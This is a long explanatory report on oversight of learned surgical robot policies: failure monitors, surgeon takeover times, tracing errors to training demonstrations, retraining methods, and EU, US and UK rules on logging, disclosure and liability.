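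In 40 trials on chicken and beef, the robot would have failed 21 times on its own. It requested help in 19 of those trials, and in 4 of the 19 that would have succeeded without help. With help, 95% of trials succeeded, compared with 47.5% without, but a person finished the task whenever the robot requested help. A stricter rule that also considered disagreement about rotation missed only one failure, but it triggered unnecessary requests in 9 of the 19 trials that would have succeeded anyway.

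Thompson and colleagues treat needless requests as a danger because they may distract a surgeon from a problem elsewhere. They therefore set the threshold to minimise the number of missed failures plus the number of failures that needless requests are expected to cause. If one needless request in 50 caused a failure, 50 of them would count the same as one missed failure.

Huang and colleagues tried a version of this method and several other monitors on their own recordings.

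| Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| FoMo-FD, wrist camera | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| FoMo-FD, fixed camera | 46.2% | 0% |
| How unusual each picture is, wrist camera | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Disagreement among three policies | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| Spread of the movements one policy might make | 29.4% | 0% |
| Vision-language model, wrist camera | 17.8% | 16.2% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Thompson and colleagues because it used three networks instead of five and a different kind of policy. But even with more networks, disagreement may not reveal an error that they all share. If the duct was on the left in every recording, all five networks may learn to go left, and they will agree completely even when this takes them to the wrong tube.

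The last monitor in the table is a model that processes images and text. It received a description of the task and possible failures, along with one frame per second, and judged whether something had gone wrong. Unlike a score, the output of such a model could also describe the problem to the surgeon. This model was fairly small and wasn't trained specifically for the task, so its result is weak evidence of what a stronger model could do. It did detect 9 of the 10 cases in which someone disturbed the shunt, so its performance varied greatly with the type of failure.

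*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) gives a vision-language model a narrower task, which is to check whether the robot is making progress. Another part of the same system, Sentinel, checks whether the policy's successive plans for the same moment contradict each other, a sign of erratic behaviour. These checks would tell a surgeon whether the robot was stuck or behaving erratically, but a robot that moved steadily to the wrong duct would probably pass both.

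A monitor based on written rules can be more precise about what is wrong. Manganaris and colleagues describe signal temporal logic, in which a rule has a score for how far the robot satisfies or violates it. "Always keep the clip applier at least 5 millimetres from the common bile duct" becomes

□(*d* ≥ 5)

where □ means "always" and *d* is the distance in millimetres. The score is the smallest value of *d* − 5 so far. If the applier has come no closer than 9 millimetres, the score is 4, and if it comes within 3 millimetres, the score is −2. The surgeon could see which rule the robot had broken and by how much, or get a warning as the score approached zero. As with the rule about a clear view, though, the score depends on a network's reading of the camera image.

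### How fast a supervisor can take over

These warnings are useful only if the surgeon has time to respond. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* calls time the most crucial factor in a handover, but found that studies of surgical automation rarely test handovers. It also warns that the surgeon's awareness of the situation may decline while the robot works. The most relevant measurements come from studies of driving.

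Nagy, Drexler and colleagues (2020), in *Situation Awareness at Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, used a da Vinci console as a driving simulator, with the surgeon's hand controls as a steering wheel. Seven people typed text messages while the car drove itself. After 40 to 60 seconds, an alarm sounded three seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian, and they had to look into the console and take control. Their average reaction times ranged from roughly 1.6 to 3.2 seconds. Timing stopped at the first large turn of the wheel or press of the brake, so these figures exclude the time needed to regain full control.

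People take much longer to resume control when nothing seems urgent. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that researchers who ran a simulator study advised designers to consider the whole range of takeover times as well as the average. According to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, the study's 26 participants drove at a simulated 70 miles per hour, sometimes with a distracting task, and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control.

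A supervising surgeon should be watching the operation, so she may react faster than someone who is texting. But her judgment is harder than spotting a pedestrian in the road, because a clip applier near the wrong duct looks much like one near the right duct.

Experience may not make a surgeon quicker to intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices supervising a robot as it navigated a map stepped in significantly earlier than experienced users, who waited until closer to the point of failure because they expected the robot to recover on its own. SRT-H corrected itself about six times per procedure, so a surgeon who had watched it for months would have good reason to wait, and might fail to stop an approach that it was not going to correct.

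Adding FoMo-FD's average delay to the average reaction times at the da Vinci console gives a total of about 2.6 to 4.2 seconds. SRT-H could finish closing the clip in that time. It would be safer for the robot to stop by itself when the alarm sounds and then ask for help. Unlike a car at 70 miles per hour, a robot arm can usually hold still while a person works out what is happening. But holding still can cause harm if a vessel is bleeding or a grasper is pulling hard on the tissue.

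### Before the clip closes

Suppose inflammation has pulled the common bile duct up beside the gallbladder, where it looks like the cystic duct, and a robot like SRT-H is about to clip it. If the labels are right, the surgeon can read "common bile duct" on the tube before the clip applier moves. If the inflammation has also caused the labelling network to make an error, the tube has the wrong label, and she may be less suspicious than she would have been with no label. The sub-task instruction, "clip the duct", is correct, so it doesn't reveal the error. The preview shows the applier's jaws around the left-hand tube about two seconds before they get there. The failure alarm probably stays silent, because the approach is smooth.

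The surgeon therefore has at most two seconds to see where the clip is going, recognise the duct and press stop, which is about as long as the quicker drivers needed just to react. The robot could instead halt with its jaws open around the tube and wait for her approval. SRT-H's procedure has six clips and two cuts, so the robot would pause eight times, adding 80 seconds if each pause lasted ten seconds. During each pause, she could look at the tissue from another angle or ask a colleague.

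After the robot has placed many clips correctly, the surgeon might start approving them without looking. The spinal headset tracks the surgeon's eyes to estimate attention, and a surgical robot could use similar tracking to keep the jaws open until she had looked at the tube. The tracking could not show whether she had recognised the duct.

Once the surgeon has stopped the robot, she can redirect it or take over. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017) defines supervised autonomy as the surgeon overseeing the operation and giving high-level commands while the robot executes the movements. Such commands would work well for some errors. If the robot is on the wrong step, she can replace "cut the duct" with "clip the duct". If the jaws are slightly off the right tube, she can give a corrective instruction of the kind SRT-H learned. If the scene is unfamiliar because of blood on the lens, someone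 can clean the lens before the robot continues.

Redirecting the robot is riskier when it has misidentified the anatomy. SRT-H's corrective instructions describe movements, and nobody has shown that it could use a correction such as "that is the common bile duct". The surgeon could move the applier to the right, but if the policy had learned to clip the left-hand tube, its next prediction might send the applier back there. She would do better to take over and place the clips herself, much as operators in Thompson and colleagues' trials used the da Vinci's controls to finish a task. Thompson and colleagues leave to later work the question of when people feel confident enough to hand control back. After such an error she should be slow to do so, because nothing she did at the console has changed what the policy learned.

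## Explanations for correcting the robot between operations

The supervising surgeon had to know where the robot was going to put the clip, but the people who change its policy after the operation need an explanation of what in its training led it to choose that spot.

### Finding the fault

The demonstrations may be at fault, either because an operator did something unwise or because nobody showed the robot what to do in this kind of tissue.

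The labels can be wrong even when the operator moved correctly. In imitation learning, the label for each image is the movement that followed it. Chen and colleagues had to estimate instrument positions from surgical videos, and their estimates were off by an average of 6.3 millimetres for a needle driver and 9.5 millimetres for curved scissors. Their policies learned from the change in position between frames, so a constant offset would do little harm, but an error that varied from frame to frame would teach the policies movements that the operator had not made.

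The training objective may leave out something that matters to surgeons. Imitation usually rewards closeness to the operator's movement, so a two-millimetre error counts the same in open space as it does beside the common bile duct. In *SutureBot*, Haworth, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained policies to stitch a practice pad with the laboratory version of the da Vinci. Without a target, the policies could only put the needle roughly where operators usually had, and two missed the intended entry point by averages of 3.2 and 3.9 millimetres. When the team marked the target on the image, the errors fell to 1.3 and 1.0 millimetres. More demonstrations of the same kind would hardly have helped, because the policies' input would still not have specified where the needle should go.

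Finally, the robot may have been trained well for conditions that differ from those it now works in, as when a policy trained on phantoms is used on real tissue.

A team can narrow down the cause of an error by looking for the recordings that most resemble the scene where it happened. If there are none, the setting is new to the policy. If the operators in those recordings made the same mistake, the problem is in the demonstrations. If the stored movements don't match the video, the labels are wrong. If the demonstrations and labels both look right and the robot still did something else, the team should examine the objective or check whether the policy is responding to something in the image that the operators ignored.

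The team also has to find out when the error began. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), AI agents revised a robot's program after the robot failed. When the task was hanging up a tool, an agent that got feedback only on whole attempts kept rewriting the final reaching movement, and the robot succeeded in 7% of new trials. The same kind of feedback led to 90% success at packing syringes, where a syringe lying across the edge of the container makes the mistake obvious.

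People can classify a robot's failures fairly consistently if they have good records. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), three reviewers independently classified 30 failures of a simulated robot, and their majority verdict matched the original classification in 27. They had the video, the robot's plans and the simulator's record of where every object was. A surgical team could get the video and the plans from a recorder, but would have to judge the position of the tissue from the video.

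### Tracing a failure to demonstrations

If the demonstrations are at fault, the team has to find the harmful ones. SRT-H learned from over 18,000 demonstrations, which would take about 20 hours to watch. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behavior. The team could measure a demonstration's contribution directly by retraining the policy without it and testing again, but doing this for every demonstration would be impractical.

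An influence function estimates the answer without retraining. Suppose the developer gives one demonstration, ξ, slightly more weight in training. The parameters shift a little, and so does the policy's average score, *J*. The influence of ξ is the rate at which *J* changes as the extra weight ε increases from zero:

Ψ(ξ) = d*J*/dε = −∇*J*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(ξ)

Here ∇ℓ(ξ) describes how the policy's error on that demonstration changes with each parameter, and ∇*J* describes how the score does. *H*, the Hessian, measures how sharply the error over all the training data rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. The minus sign appears because training moves the parameters in a direction that reduces the error. With *n* demonstrations, leaving out ξ changes the score by about −Ψ(ξ)/*n*, and halving its weight changes the score by half as much.

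Suppose a policy learns only how far from the duct to grip, and training sets this distance to the average of 100 demonstrations. Operators gripped 6 millimetres away in 95 of them and 1 millimetre away in the other five, so the policy grips at 5.75 millimetres. Suppose too that each extra millimetre raises the success rate by 4 percentage points. For one of the close grips, ∇ℓ is 5.75 − 1 = 4.75, *H* is 1 and ∇*J* is 4, so Ψ is −19. Leaving that demonstration out should raise the success rate by 0.19 points. For all five, the estimated gain is 0.95 points, while retraining would give exactly 1. The estimate gets less accurate as the team removes more data.

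With a real robot, nobody can calculate ∇*J* directly, because success depends on how the world responds to the robot's movements. Agia's thesis on deployment-time reliability deals with this by using a method that Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) introduced in *CUPID*. The robot attempts the task *m* times, and each attempt gets a score *R* of 1 for success or −1 for failure. Then

Ψ̂(ξ) = (1/*m*) Σ (*R*/*T*) ΣΣ ψ

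where the first sum runs over the attempts and *T* is the number of steps in each. The double sum pairs every movement the robot made with every moment of the demonstration. For each pair, ψ is the influence of that moment on the probability of that movement, which comes from the same formula with the logarithm of the probability in place of *J*. A demonstration gets a low score if it made the movements in failed attempts more likely.

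This gives every movement in a failed attempt a −1, including the good ones, so the method needs enough attempts for the good movements to appear in successful attempts too. In simulation, the ranking of demonstrations settled after 25 to 50 attempts on two tasks and 50 to 100 on a harder one.

The method also relies on approximations. Software compresses the gradients to 4,000 numbers, and the mathematics assumes that training has found a single best setting of the parameters, which is rarely true of a neural network. Agia and colleagues found that the most obvious way to approximate ψ worked poorly for their type of policy, because the training moments it ranked highest seldom resembled what the robot was doing.

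They tested the method on a physical robot arm, though not a surgical one. In one task, the arm had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if the book stood alone and vertically if another lay on top. The training data contained 120 demonstrations.

| Background | Horizontal pulls | Vertical pulls |
|---|---|---|
| White | 60 | 20 |
| Dark | 0 | 40 |

In tests against a white background, the policy often pulled horizontally even when a book was on top, and the book fell. The policy succeeded in 44% of 25 attempts. The attribution method gave low scores to horizontal pulls against white, although nobody had specified that the background mattered. After the team used the scores to rebalance the data and retrained the policy, it succeeded in 84% of attempts. This is good evidence that attribution can help remove a shortcut that nobody has identified beforehand, which neither heat maps nor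 tests of suspected rules do reliably.

In another task, the arm had to tuck a box under a shelf. The data contained 80 demonstrations of sliding the box and 40 of lifting it into place first. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the box, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the box and failed every time. After training on data chosen by influence, the policy succeeded in 84–88% of attempts.

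Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, found that plain influence scores were noisy for single moments and favoured some moments, such as grasping, over others that the policy needed to learn. They therefore averaged the scores over each demonstration. Their method compares the training data with a few examples of good behaviour and needs no failed attempts. On real robots, it improved success rates by up to 30% over other selection methods. Surgeons could influence what the robot learns by choosing the good examples, without examining the network.

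Methods of this kind can score only recorded demonstrations. If the training data contained no inflamed tissue, the software would still rank the demonstrations, but the team would learn little from the ranking about what was missing. The ranking also doesn't show what the harmful demonstrations have in common, so a person has to watch them to find out.

### What a surgeon can see in a demonstration

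A surgeon may find it easier to judge demonstrations than to interpret a heat map. A demonstration is a short video of someone operating, and surgeons judge operations throughout their careers. She can object that the grasper is too close to the duct, or that it's pulling in the wrong direction. To object to a heat map, she would have to know what the colours measure and how they should look. If attribution singled out 50 of SRT-H's demonstrations, she could watch them all in under four minutes. This argument is based on how surgeons work, and an experiment would have to confirm it.

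Some evidence suggests that a surgeon should not judge demonstrations by eye alone. In simulation, Agia and colleagues compared their method, which selects demonstrations by influence, with one that selected demonstrations people had rated higher in quality. Policies trained on the influence-selected data did as well or better. On one task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. A surgeon who discarded every clumsy recording might likewise throw away examples the robot needed, such as a messy but successful recovery. She might also approve every demonstration of sliding the box, since all of them succeeded.

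Software can also look for poor demonstrations, but it may miss the ones that would worry a surgeon most. *Learning from the Best* (2026) argues that smooth movement is a sign of skill, and reports that policies trained on fewer, smoother demonstrations often match or outperform policies trained on all of them. Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, spoiled 40% of the demonstrations in a simple simulator by making the robot drop the object partway. Ranking by smoothness tended to place the spoiled demonstrations above the good ones. A policy trained on the mixture succeeded 36.0% of the time, compared with 62.7% for one trained only on good demonstrations. Using the best of the seven automatic measures, which tracked where the arm and object went, raised success to only 48.0%.

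Bedi chose a defect that measures of movement alone were likely to miss, and a toy simulator is very different from surgery. Even so, the two papers are compatible, because smoothness can identify a shaky operator, but someone who steadily grips the wrong place will still score well on it.

### Ways to change the policy

Removing demonstrations is only one way to correct a policy. Each method in the table divides the work between a clinician and a developer.

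| Method | Clinician's part | Developer's part | Explanation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or reweight demonstrations | Judges the recordings that software has singled out | Computes influence and retrains | Which demonstrations led to the failure |
| Add recoveries | Shows the right movement | Runs the policy, adds the recordings and retrains | Where the mistake began |
| Spoken corrections | Says what the robot should do instead | Matches the words to the images and retrains | What the robot is about to do |
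| Penalise a wrong feature | Marks what should not matter | Adds the penalty and retrains | Which features the output depends on |
| Edit a rule | Rejects a step or changes the rule | Checks how the new rule affects other situations | The rule itself |

The clinician can help correct the robot without programming, but she can't correct a neural network alone because the developer has the training data and parameters. The developer also has to check that the new policy still performs well wherever the old one did.

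The best-known way to add recoveries is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It has five steps:

1. The developer trains a policy on the original demonstrations.
2. The robot runs the policy while a computer records the situations it gets into.
3. An expert supplies the right movement for each of those situations.
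4. The developer adds the expert's answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
5. The team repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps the policy that does best in validation.

*Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes the fourth step as

π̂ₜ₊₁ = argmin_π Σ ℓ(π(*s*), π\*(*s*))

where the sum runs over every situation *s* recorded so far, π\*(*s*) is the expert's movement, and ℓ measures how far the new policy's movement is from it. The data therefore cover the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to.

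A surgeon supplies the movement by demonstrating it at the controls. Haworth and colleagues ran an early policy on the practice pad, noted its common failures, then recorded people completing the task from those failed positions. These recoveries make up 454 of their 1,890 demonstrations.

In *Recova* (2026), DAgger raised a robot's average success on tabletop tasks from 23.8% to 77.5%. On one task, picking up a mahjong tile, people had to take over in seven of eight attempts in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth.

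In a variant called human-gated DAgger, the operator takes over when she sees an error or expects one. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) compares this with letting her correct the robot from a preview, before it moves. Correcting from a preview would suit surgery, because the operator can record a correction without letting the robot damage tissue.

Training on recorded recoveries can introduce new errors. If the recording starts too early, it includes the approach to the bad position, and the policy may learn to copy that too. Surgeons may also recover differently, and if one steers left around a vessel and another steers right, a policy trained to minimise its average error may go straight through the vessel.

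Spoken corrections, which helped train SRT-H's upper network, require less from the clinician. They can fix a wrong choice of step or direction, but if the lower network responds badly to the right instruction, the developer has to retrain that network too. And if the surgeon says "move right" a second late, the software may pair her words with an image in which the instrument should no longer move right. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (2026) describes RACER, a system that combines both approaches by attaching detailed verbal descriptions to recorded recoveries.

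Another method penalises a model for relying on the wrong features. Andrew Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a term to the training objective:

loss = prediction error + λ Σ (*A*ᵢ × ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ)²

An expert sets *A*ᵢ to 1 for each input that should not matter and to 0 for the rest. *F* is the network's output, ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ is the gradient that heat maps also use, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In one test, pictures of digits had grey patches whose shade revealed the digit in training but was random in testing. With the penalty, the network learned to ignore the patches. Schramowski and colleagues (2020) worked with plant scientists on a network that identified diseased leaves partly from the background. The scientists marked the background as irrelevant, and the network learned to rely on the leaf.

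The method is harder to apply to the hypothetical robot that clips when the tissue shines. The shine is on the duct, so marking those pixels as irrelevant would also penalise the policy for using the duct. The gradient for a feature can also be zero even though the network depends on that feature, in which case the penalty has no effect. Even if the penalty works, the network may switch to another shortcut. Ross and colleagues suggest making use of this switching when nobody knows which features are wrong. The developer trains several models, penalising each for relying on the same features as those before it, and an expert chooses among them.

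Editing a rule gives a clinician the most direct control, but only over decisions that an interpretable planner makes. Even a readable correction can introduce an error, as in the ring exercise, when a revised rule no longer required an open gripper.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose a policy controls a grasper that holds the gallbladder aside, and surgeons think the grasper grips too close to the cystic duct when the tissue is inflamed. This case and its numbers are hypothetical.

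The developers run the policy on 60 specimens outside the body. The surgeons count a grip within five millimetres of the duct as a failure, because the robot completes its task in most of these attempts and would otherwise score 1. The policy grips too close to the duct in 13 of 30 inflamed specimens and 1 of 30 ordinary ones.

In the videos, the grasper goes straight to the bad position, so the error is in the choice of where to grip, not a later slip. The stored movements match the videos, which makes a labelling fault unlikely. The training data contain 60 demonstrations on inflamed tissue, and the developers use an influence function to find those that contributed most to the close grips. Twelve of them come from the same operator.

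A surgeon watches the twelve recordings. In two, she thinks there was nowhere else to grip. In the other ten, the swollen gallbladder kept slipping, so the operator moved down to thinner tissue near the duct, which was easier to hold. The heat map for these grips had highlighted the thin tissue, but she had taken that to mean the robot recognised the duct.

Deleting the ten demonstrations would leave only 50 on inflamed tissue, so the surgeon also records 40 new ones, some of which start with the grasper already too close. The developers train a policy on the corrected data. For comparison, they train another on the old data from a new random starting point. They test both on 30 new inflamed specimens, because the earlier specimens influenced the choice of which demonstrations to remove.

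| Result in 30 inflamed specimens | Retrained on old data | Retrained on corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Gripped too close to the duct | 12 | 2 |
| Lost hold of the gallbladder | 3 | 8 |

The comparison makes it unlikely that retraining alone fixed the problem. But two failures in 30 are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 22%, and the grasper may lose its hold more often under the new policy because it now grips thicker, more slippery tissue. The developers can measure how often that happens, but the surgeons have to decide whether keeping the grasper away from the duct justifies the risk of dropping the gallbladder. If they accept that risk, the team still has to repeat the tests on ordinary tissue and, for a robot already in clinical use, find out whether the change needs a regulator's approval.

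## What law and regulators require

Developers who retrain a grasper to stay further from the cystic duct may need a regulator's permission before surgeons can use it on patients again. Whether they must also explain why it gripped too close is a separate question. The word "explainability" obscures this question because people use it for at least five legal duties.

| Duty | What it would mean for a robot that might clip the wrong duct |
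|---|---|
| Logging | The robot records what it does, so that people can reconstruct the operation |
| Disclosure | The manufacturer tells the hospital what the robot can do and where it fails |
| Interpretability | The surgeon can understand what the robot's output means |
| Oversight | The surgeon can monitor the robot, overrule it and stop it |
| Explanation to the patient | Someone tells an injured patient why the robot did what it did |

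A manufacturer could keep excellent logs, disclose every known weakness and fit a reliable stop button without anyone knowing why the robot's policy chooses one tube over another. "Interpretability" can refer to understanding what an output means or to knowing what produced it, and a surgeon can have the first without the second.

Most of the relevant rules apply only once a company sells a robot or a hospital starts using it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts systems built and used solely for research, so it would not cover a robot like SRT-H, which has so far operated on pig tissue in a laboratory.

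### The EU's AI Act

Most requirements of the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) apply only to "high-risk" systems. AI is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if EU device law requires an outside body to assess the device before sale. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that this covers the vast majority of AI-enabled devices and excludes only a narrow group that manufacturers may certify themselves. Robots that cut tissue are not in that group.

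| Article | Duty | Who has to comply | Does it cover a surgical robot with a learned policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Logging | Manufacturer | Yes, from August 2028 |
| 13 | Disclosure and some interpretability | Manufacturer | Yes, from August 2028 |
| 14 | Oversight | Manufacturer | Yes, from August 2028 |
| 26 | Oversight and keeping the logs | Hospital | Yes, from August 2028 |
| 86 | Explanation to the person affected | Whoever used the system to make the decision | No |

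Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify dangerous situations and monitor the system after sale, but the article doesn't specify what a surgical robot should record. It lists detailed requirements only for systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. A manufacturer might therefore argue that a log of instructions and alarms is enough, although investigators would also need the camera images to replay the policy's choices. Manufacturers and hospitals must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. A patient could easily take longer than that to find out that a robot had injured her bile duct and consult a lawyer.

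Article 13 requires the instructions to state how accurate the system is and to describe foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger someone's health. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance on particular groups of patients and the data behind it. A company selling a robot trained on SRT-H's data would almost certainly have to disclose that the developers had excluded abnormal anatomy.

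Article 14 requires the robot to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. The supervising surgeon must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it in a safe state. She must also be able to stay aware of her tendency to rely on it too much. These measures must suit the robot's risks and autonomy, so a stop button may not be enough if the robot gives her only about two seconds' warning. A pause before each clip would help her more than a stop button. The article also mentions "interpretation tools", and a manufacturer might find it cheaper to add a heat map, but experiments with clinicians give little reason to think it would help her catch an error.

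Article 86 of the EU AI Act is the only one of these provisions that gives the affected person a right to an explanation. She is entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. But the right covers only uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and sorting emergency patients by urgency. Medical devices come under Annex I. A patient could therefore use Article 86 to ask why software had put her low in the queue for emergency treatment, but not why a robot had clipped her common bile duct.

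Someone seeking an explanation might turn to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of significant decisions that a computer makes about them with no human involvement. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had turned a woman down after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone was not enough.

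A patient's lawyer could argue that a robot's placing of a clip is a fully automated decision under the GDPR. The surgeon's supervision weakens this argument, because it may mean the decision is not fully automated. The GDPR governs how organisations use people's data, so it is also unclear whether a court would extend its rights concerning automated decisions to a movement inside someone's body.

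### New dates and a possible exemption

None of the AI Act's high-risk duties applies to surgical robots yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act on 8 July 2026, and the amendment took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For medical devices, this is a one-year delay.

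Systems already on the market have longer to comply, because the Act applies to most of them only after a significant change in their design. Under the Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus, if a manufacturer had sold one unit before the deadline, later units of the same model would also benefit. A company could then sell one robot in July 2028 and hundreds of identical ones afterwards without meeting Articles 12 to 14. Retraining the policy might end this exemption, which could discourage the company from correcting a known fault.

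Manufacturers had lobbied to comply through device law alone. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe complained that industrial AI had won an exemption but medical devices had not. Under the political agreement of May 2026, as Taylor Wessing describe it, manufacturers must satisfy both device law and the AI Act, but the Commission can limit requirements in the AI Act that duplicate device law. The agreement also narrows the term "safety component" to exclude AI that only makes a device more convenient or efficient, unless its failure would endanger someone. This might exclude a program that schedules a robot's maintenance, but it would not exclude a policy that moves scissors inside a patient.

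In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making device law the primary framework for medical devices and limiting how far the AI Act applies to them. If the Parliament and the Council agree before August 2028, Articles 12 to 14 of the Act may never apply directly to surgical robots. The Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to describe a device's performance and remaining risks and to report serious incidents, but it has no wording like Article 13's on interpreting outputs.

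### Compensation without an explanation

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, but an injured patient still has to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. This could be very difficult if the defect is somewhere in a neural network's parameters.

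The directive makes this easier. If she shows her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, if the cost is proportionate. For example, a manufacturer might have to turn a log of coordinates into a readable timeline. But the duty covers only evidence at the manufacturer's disposal, so a court could not order the manufacturer to disclose a reason that nobody has found.

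The other help is a set of presumptions. The court must presume a defect if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the injury in ordinary use.

The directive's introduction gives missing logging equipment as an example of an unmet requirement. So if Article 12 comes to apply to surgical robots, a manufacturer that leaves out this equipment could find it much harder to defend itself in court.

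The patient also benefits from a presumption if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its effect. She then need only show that the defect or effect is likely. The introduction lists innovative medical devices and machine learning as examples of such complexity, and states that she does not have to explain an AI system's characteristics to show that proof is excessively difficult.

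Suppose a robot clips a patient's common bile duct instead of the cystic duct, and the video shows ordinary anatomy, good light and no interference from the surgeon. Expert witnesses say that a properly working robot would not have made this error. A court could decide that a defect was likely and presume one, even if no expert could say why the policy chose the wrong duct. The manufacturer could try to rebut the presumption, but being unable to explain the error would weaken its case. The patient could be compensated without an explanation of the error, and the manufacturer would bear the cost of the policy's opacity.

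The directive does not cover claims that a surgeon or hospital was negligent, which remain under national law. The Commission proposed a second directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The United States

American law has a test that depends on whether a clinician can check the basis of software's advice, and it is easy to mistake for a duty to explain. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The test is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and software has to meet all four conditions:

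1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables her to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

A program that recommends a drug dose and shows the guideline and kidney results behind it might pass the test. Robot control software would fail because it analyses images from the endoscope, outputs movements instead of recommendations, and moves the arms before the surgeon can review the basis for the movement. In its revised guidance on the test (January 2026), the FDA also treats urgency as a problem, because a professional may have no time to review anything.

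Software can lawfully fail the test, but the FDA then regulates it as a device. The agency can authorise an opaque device if the evidence for its safety and effectiveness is good enough. Developers of some advisory programs therefore benefit from making the programs' reasoning reviewable, but the test doesn't require developers of surgical robots to do the same.

Manufacturers must by law cover relevant hazards and precautions in their labelling and report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, normally within 30 days. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), a case about a prostate operation with a da Vinci robot, the Supreme Court of Washington State held that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital that bought the robot, even if it had warned the surgeon. A hospital that bought a robot with a learned policy would clearly want to know which kinds of anatomy were missing from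 the training data.

The FDA has no general rule on device logging like Article 12 of the EU AI Act. Its cybersecurity guidance recommends that devices log security events, but those logs might not record where a learned policy moved the instruments.

The FDA deals with transparency mainly through advice. In June 2024 it published guiding principles with Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The principles define explainability as the degree to which a person can understand an explanation of the device's logic, meaning how it reached an output or the basis for an action. They recommend telling users about a device's purpose, development and performance and, "when available", its logic. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices suggests a model card, a short summary of a model's purpose, testing and weaknesses. A manufacturer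 could complete such a card for SRT-H without learning anything new about what is in its parameters.

### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, surgical robots come under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which have no article on explaining AI. In MHRA's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, a response to an advisory body called the Regulatory Horizons Council, the government accepted that manufacturers should state how far people can interpret and interrogate the basis of a device's outputs. The recommendation is for disclosure, so a manufacturer could meet it by truthfully stating that nobody can interpret the basis of its robot's movements.

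The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) to advise on a new framework, and the Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. The Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). In workshops for the Health Foundation, 78 members of the public ranked accuracy as their top priority and considered human oversight a critical condition. They also wanted proportionate regulation and no group to receive worse care. The MHRA's summary does not mention a demand for the reasons behind each output, although patients told the Commission they want to know when AI is used in their care.

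Staged authorisation is the recommendation that would matter most for a robot like SRT-H. The MHRA compare it to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. Hospitals would use a new model under close supervision and tight restrictions until it had proved safe in practice. This would limit the harm a robot could do while evidence of its reliability accumulates. A manufacturer could complete every stage without explaining the robot's learned policy.

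Other recommendations concern monitoring, disclosure and responsibility:

- Manufacturers may have to provide model cards and "dynamic labelling" that changes as the device does, according to Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026).
- The public should be able to search for safety information on a particular device, including adverse incidents.
- Contracts between manufacturers and hospitals should set out who is responsible for which risk controls. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* lists this as Recommendation 28.
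- The MHRA should have stronger powers of enforcement. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* mentions fines for manufacturers that break the law.

The Commission hopes that clearer contracts will stop front-line staff from bearing all the responsibility once a device is in use. Mills & Reeve note that the report also discusses "liability sinks", the tendency for clinicians to end up with the blame, but leaves the question of liability to other projects already under way. For now, a British patient who sues a manufacturer under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 has to prove the defect without the EU directive's presumptions.

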